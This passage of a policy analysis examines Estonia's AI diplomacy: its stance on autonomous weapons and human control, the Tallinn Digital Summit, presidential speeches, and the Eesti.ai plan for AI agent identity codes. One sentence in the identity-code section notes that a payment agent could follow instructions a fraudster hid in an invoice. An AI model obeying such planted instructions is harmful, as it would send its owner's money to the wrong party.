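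Estonia held that no definition should decide future policy in advance. It thought a definition based on technology would soon be out of date, and preferred to look at which functions people hand over to the machine. It was most concerned about machines selecting and attacking targets, and less about drones that only navigate by themselves.

The fullest account of Estonia's views on human control is a statement from March 2019. Estonia (2019) aligned itself with the EU's statement and added several points of its own. It agreed that humans must keep ultimate control over the use of force and responsibility for it, but denied that this follows from any separate rule of international law. In its view, human control is a practical means of complying with existing rules, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. People must therefore exercise as much control as the weapon needs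 to operate lawfully, which depends on the weapon and its surroundings. For instance, a system that shoots down missiles might need little supervision over the open sea but far more near a busy airport.

Some critics argued that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, because a machine cannot recognise a lawful target or judge whether an attack would do disproportionate harm to civilians. Estonia replied that the law imposes these duties on states and people, not on weapons, so the test is whether an operator can use the weapon lawfully. A state must be satisfied of this before deploying the weapon, and a commander must then judge whether it is safe to rely on it in the particular situation. Estonia thought a combination of such steps would provide adequate control, and cited an Australian proposal as an example.

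This is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are always unlawful. An operator can surely use a radar-hunting munition lawfully if there are no civilians nearby. But Estonia's standard sets no minimum level of human control. Two armies could leave very different decisions to the same machine, and each could claim that it had kept as much control as the law required.

Estonia's argument also doesn't address the view that some of these weapons are wrong even when their use is lawful. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. It objects that the prohibitions in the group's draft text largely repeat existing humanitarian law, though a government that considers existing law sufficient would see this as a strength.

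Many other states have wanted new law. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that at the April 2018 meeting, Austria and others proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. A group of African states wanted a ban on weapons outside human control, and the Non-Aligned Movement called for a treaty with prohibitions and regulations.

Idarand raises two legal objections to a ban: states have never banned a weapon in advance without first agreeing that it exists, and they have no common definition of this one. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons weakens the first objection, because CCW states adopted it before any army had used such weapons in war, although they did agree on what they were banning. The lack of a definition is an obstacle, but negotiators often settle definitions while writing a treaty, so it is a weak reason to refuse to negotiate.

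His stronger argument is that restraint among democracies would give less scrupulous adversaries an advantage. How serious this danger is depends on where a ban is negotiated. The CCW works by consensus, so a ban there would need Russia's agreement, though Russia might still break it. If supporters wrote a treaty elsewhere, Russia could stay out.

The talks have since moved somewhat closer to Estonia's wording, though not necessarily to its conclusion. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), by a group of states, notes growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", close to Estonia's 2019 wording. But the same states consider the draft text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, sees some momentum for such negotiations but finds the great powers reluctant. Under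 the consensus rule, any one of them can block a decision.

Estonia has been willing to support non-binding rules in the meantime, and endorsed the American-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It has become warier of binding bans that Russia, its main adversary, does not share. In 2025 its parliament voted to leave the treaty that prohibits anti-personnel mines, which Russia never joined.

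## The Tallinn Digital Summit and what Estonia's leaders say about AI

The Tallinn Digital Summit is an invitation-only conference that Estonia's prime minister hosts roughly once a year for politicians, officials and technology executives. Estonia can choose the subject and the guests, whereas at the Council of Europe and the UN it mostly works on texts that others have started. The International Centre for Defence and Security, a think tank in Tallinn, organises the summit with the Government Office and the ministries for foreign affairs, digital policy and the economy. Despite this official backing, the summit's programme notes are not cabinet positions.

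### From EU leaders to an AI conference

The first summit, in September 2017, differed from the later ones because Estonia held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, and the heads of state and government of the 28 member states came to Tallinn to discuss digital policy. It also has the clearest link to later AI policy. Three weeks later, the same leaders met in Brussels, referred to the Tallinn discussion and asked the European Commission for a European approach to AI by early 2018. The Commission published one that April, and the AI Act grew out of the work that followed. Estonia can take some credit for getting EU leaders to spend a day on digital policy, although they might well have asked for an AI strategy anyway.

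AI was the main subject of the next two summits. In 2018 the participants discussed how states could use AI and freely moving data, and in 2019 they discussed the benefits and risks of AI in government, business and society. According to the Tallinn Digital Summit's own history, the organisers then turned to secure infrastructure links between friendly countries (2021 and 2022), democracy and technology (2023), and digital security (2024). Estonia therefore made AI the main theme well before ChatGPT was released, and chose other main themes for the two summits after the release.

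AI returned to the top of the summit's agenda in October 2025, when more than 1,000 delegates attended 56 sessions on "secure and resilient AI futures". The speakers included Prime Minister Kristen Michal, EU foreign policy chief Kaja Kallas, and executives from Mistral AI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google. *Collectively at the Crossroads*, the summit's concept paper, gives priority to cheaper government, stronger cyber defence and AI in schools. It stresses the danger of criminals, often protected by states, who exploit AI faster than defenders can respond.

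The organisers' history lists themes, sessions and prominent guests, but no declaration or agreement from any summit after 2017. The 2025 programme also included confidential discussions, meetings between governments and companies, and an exhibition of Estonian technology. These may have led to contracts or alliances, but an outsider cannot trace them to the summit. The event is probably best judged as a way to make contacts and advertise Estonia, and by that measure the guest list is impressive for a country of its size.

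The theme of the summit on 5–6 November 2026 was "How to Thrive in the Agentic Era?" The organisers promoted the "agentic state", in which AI agents handle most of people's dealings with public services. They also wanted "middle powers", democracies that are not AI superpowers, to cooperate on AI. Under their concept, these countries can either absorb or adapt standards, or build an agentic state of their own. The concept proposes discussion and partnerships, but no text for governments to sign.

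One passage of the 2026 concept for the Tallinn Digital Summit, which the Foreign Ministry co-organises, is hard to reconcile with Estonian foreign policy. The concept compares the present with the 20th century, when the Geneva Conventions provided a framework for war, and states that "no equivalent yet exists for the agentic era". In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Estonia has argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The passage reads more naturally as a call for new rules, but the two views are compatible if the organisers only meant that states need more guidance on applying the existing ones.

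The organisers of the Tallinn Digital Summit also announced two speakers who have warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who served on the UN advisory body. Their invitation shows that the organisers were willing to have this concern raised, but not that the government shares it. The meeting's three main themes were partnerships, defence and competitiveness.

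### Digital Nations

Digital Nations is a smaller forum for digital policy that Estonia co-founded in London in 2014 with the United Kingdom, Israel, New Zealand and South Korea. It was originally called the D5, after its five founders, and later admitted Canada, Uruguay, Mexico, Portugal and Denmark. It was called the D9 for a time, but it is separate from the D9+ group of EU states and has no role in EU lawmaking. Its members compare how they run digital government, and their founding charter, which is not legally binding, commits them to principles such as open standards and open-source software.

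According to the Tallinn Digital Summit's *How to Thrive in the Agentic Era?*, Estonia chairs both the group and the Nordic-Baltic Eight, a regional forum of the five Nordic and three Baltic countries, in 2026. The organisers link both roles to the aim of making the region the most digitally integrated in the world by 2030. A chair can set the agenda and host meetings but cannot commit the other members, so chairing mainly gives Estonia an audience for its ideas on AI agents.

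### What the presidents have said

Estonia's president has little power over policy, but a presidential speech can carry an official position. In May 2019, Kersti Kaljulaid, president from 2016 to 2021, announced at a conference in Tallinn Estonia's view of how international law applies to cyberattacks. That view included the contested claim that a state may take countermeasures on behalf of another state under attack. Her successor, Alar Karis, spoke about AI repeatedly in 2025, but in much more general terms.

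Karis gave his fullest speech on the subject in Geneva on 10 July 2025, at the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good Summit. The Baltic Times' *Estonian president attending high-level information society summit in Geneva* (2025) had announced that his speeches there would deal with creating global regulation. But in the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), he supports only "non-binding global principles", which governments would develop together with companies and civil society. He was much firmer about European law, saying that Estonia was "fully committed" to implementing the AI Act and that the Act's risk-based approach offered a global model.

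These positions are compatible if other countries copy the Act by choice, much as some have copied X-Road, but they don't address what should happen in countries that choose not to. Karis was also more positive about the Act than the government has been. Ministers and officials had complained about its risk categories since 2021, and seven months after the speech the cabinet supported delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Karis did not mention the burden on companies or ministries. The audience may partly explain the difference, since a president presenting Estonia as a model at a UN event has little reason to repeat its complaints to Brussels.

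On responsibility, Karis preferred practical tools to general appeals. He pointed out that Estonians can see when and how state bodies have accessed their personal data, and that the state has a public register of the algorithms it uses. He said government institutions have about 200 AI applications, including virtual assistants and flood detection. This openness makes misuse easier to discover. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether an algorithm treated her fairly, because a register entry describes a system in general and not how it reached one decision.

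Karis returned to education more often than to any other subject. In the 1990s Estonia's Tiger Leap programme brought computers and the internet into schools, and its new counterpart, AI Leap, gives 20,000 students and teachers free access to AI tools from leading companies. In Geneva he acknowledged growing evidence that misguided use of language models can damage people's thinking skills, and said Estonia was designing AI Leap to counter this. Its success will depend mostly on teachers, who have to set work that pupils cannot simply hand to a chatbot. The Baltic Times' *Estonian president to tech sector* (2025) reported that in March 2025 he had asked Estonia's technology companies to help, with money or in other ways, and told them that learning to use AI "does not end with schools".

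Karis also presented Estonia's development aid as a way to stop AI from widening the gap between rich and poor countries. He listed Namibia among the places where Estonia was laying the groundwork for ethical AI in public services, which was generous given how little the Estonian-built data exchange had achieved there.

Karis said much less about AI in his speeches to the UN General Assembly, where Russia's war against Ukraine came first. In *Address by the President of the Republic of Estonia Alar Karis*, Karis (2024) mentioned AI in half a sentence, wishing for a world where it "serves and not hinders humanity". In his speech of 24 September 2025, he used AI Leap as an example of what Estonia could share with others, and added that AI must serve "dignity, development, and human rights".

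Neither General Assembly speech mentions the catastrophic risk that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone kill huge numbers of people. The dangers Karis named in Geneva were deepfakes, abuse of surveillance, algorithmic manipulation, weaker thinking skills and growing inequality, which all come from people misusing AI, relying on it too much or lacking access to it. He still expected AI to change "the balance of power, societies and nations as a whole", as he told the Arraiolos Group, a circle of EU presidents with mostly limited powers, when he hosted it on 10 October 2025. He said that how AI did so was "for us to decide".

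At the same meeting, Karis called for "conscious interdependence", with Europe carving out its own role in AI, according to a statement from his office carried in The Baltic Times' *President Karis* (2025). Many European politicians instead want "digital sovereignty", by which they mean less dependence on American and Chinese technology. Karis's position suits a country whose schools use tools from global AI companies and which could not build its own versions of everything. But interdependence is safe only as long as each side needs the other about equally, and a small country that buys foreign models has little to withhold.

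Ülle Madise succeeded Karis as president on 12 October 2026. She had been Chancellor of Justice, the official who checks whether Estonian laws comply with the constitution, since 2015. Xinhua's *Estonia's new president Ulle Madise sworn into office* (2026) describes an inaugural address mainly about mutual trust, national defence and support for Ukraine.

### Michal and Eesti.ai

Prime Minister Michal talks more about growth and speed than Karis did, and he can turn his views on AI into policy. His main means of doing so is Eesti.ai, a national programme in which international experts and founders of successful start-ups advise the government. Its targets are to double the value of Estonian labour by 2035 and to grow the economy by 25% within five years and 50% within ten.

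The growth targets imply that the economy will expand by a little over 4% a year for a decade, which is ambitious but not absurd. The labour target is harder to interpret. If it means that each hour of work will produce twice as much, and the economy grows by only half, Estonians would have to work about a quarter fewer hours in total. The figures could also agree if only one of them includes inflation. The summit's organisers don't make clear which meaning the programme intends.

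Most of the projects are at an early stage. In June 2026 the most advanced was a training scheme called "Most AI-Savvy Nation", which had run 35 workshops for about 1,200 people in six cities. Its next phase is meant to reach 10,000 people, less than 1% of the population, by the end of the year. The programme's advisory board has also discussed Merepesa, a proposed test area in the Gulf of Finland and the wider Baltic Sea where developers could try out aerial, surface and underwater drones.

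The Institute of the Estonian Language is working on a problem particular to small countries, the uneven quality of language models in their languages. Its public ranking measures how well models write Estonian, what they know about Estonian culture and how well they resist propaganda. The institute has found that the simpler, cheaper models often do worse. A ministry that picks a model on price could therefore give Estonian speakers a worse service, or one that repeats propaganda more readily. The institute concludes that Estonia has to supply good training data itself, which matches the cabinet's request in Brussels for enough text in small languages.

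### Identity codes for AI agents

The AI ID code is the most ambitious idea to come out of Eesti.ai so far. On 17 June 2026, the advisory board agreed at its second meeting that Estonia should create digital identities for AI agents, and Michal backed the proposal. In the Government of Estonia's announcement, *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), he presents it as a chance to "shape one of the standards of the next digital age" and to be the first country with official identities for AI agents.

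The code is meant to spare people from handing a bot their entire digital identity, according to Stan (2026) in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*. Suppose the owner of a small bakery wants an AI agent to do her paperwork. If she let it log in as her, it could do anything she can do online, including signing contracts, and the tax board's records would show that she had done it all herself.

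With an AI ID code, the agent would have its own identity, tied to the bakery. The owner would authorize it to read the sales records, prepare a tax declaration, and draw up payments of up to €500. When the agent contacted the tax board, the board's system would identify it as software acting for the bakery, check that it was allowed to prepare a declaration, and save the draft. The owner would then read and sign the draft. If the agent tried to draw up a payment of €800, the bank would refuse. In a later dispute, the logs would show which steps the agent took and which the owner took herself.

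The government's announcement lists these kinds of limit (viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, staying below a sum) but gives no technical design, so the order of the steps here is only one possibility. The designers would have to decide who checks the agent's powers. X-Road currently authenticates only organisations, so either the organisation sending the request or the service receiving it would have to verify the agent. The designers would also have to decide whether ten copies of the same agent, working for the bakery at once, need one code or ten.

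Even a well-designed code would not make an agent reliable. An agent with permission to draw up payments of €500 could still pay the wrong supplier, or follow instructions a fraudster had hidden in an invoice. The spending limit would cap the loss on each payment, and the log would help the owner find out what went wrong. But the log would not show whether the owner, the company that supplied the agent or the bank should bear the loss. Michal said it must be clear "who is ultimately responsible". Making that clear requires a rule about liability as well as an identity for the agent.

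Another difficulty is that a code identifies only the agents whose owners use it. If the bakery owner finds it easier to give the agent her own login, services will still identify the user as her rather than the software. Estonia could forbid this, but a ban would be hard to enforce, so using the code would have to be at least as convenient as sharing a login.

On 12 November 2026 the business daily Äripäev reported in *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026) that the government had approved the creation of the code for AI agents. According to the article, the code should let services tell whether a person or an agent is acting, and make the agent's acts secure, verifiable and traceable to a particular person. Äripäev's Russian-language sister paper, Деловые ведомости, reported in *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*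 (2026) that supporters had called the plan a bold step and critics a PR stunt. Economy Minister Liina Vahtras is in charge of carrying it out.

The critics have a point about the publicity. In June an advisory board agreed to pursue an idea, and two days later the headline of Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) described the codes as already being created. Agents also may not need a new kind of identity. An Estonian company can already authorise its accountant to file its taxes, and the state could perhaps record a limited permission for software in a similar way. The government's best answer is that existing permissions go to people and organisations, whom a court can hold responsible, so services need some way to recognise a piece of software and connect it to one of them. That is a good reason to build something, though not necessarily a numbered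 identity. The November decision weakens the charge that the plan is a mere stunt, because it now has the cabinet's approval and a responsible minister, although there is not yet a working code that an agent can use.

The Estonian code would not become an international standard just by being first. EU law requires member states to recognise each other's approved electronic identities for people and organisations, but not for software, so a German authority could ignore an Estonian agent's code. Estonia would need to persuade the EU to extend the rules or persuade other countries to adopt its design. It would also compete with companies such as Visa and Mastercard, which already have networks in most of the world and in 2025 announced systems that let shops recognise a customer's AI agent. Estonia's advantage is in public services, where it controls the registers and could show other governments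 a complete system at work. However, X-Road had been running in Estonia for more than a decade before Finland opened its own platform, and companies that build and use AI agents are unlikely to wait that long for a standard.
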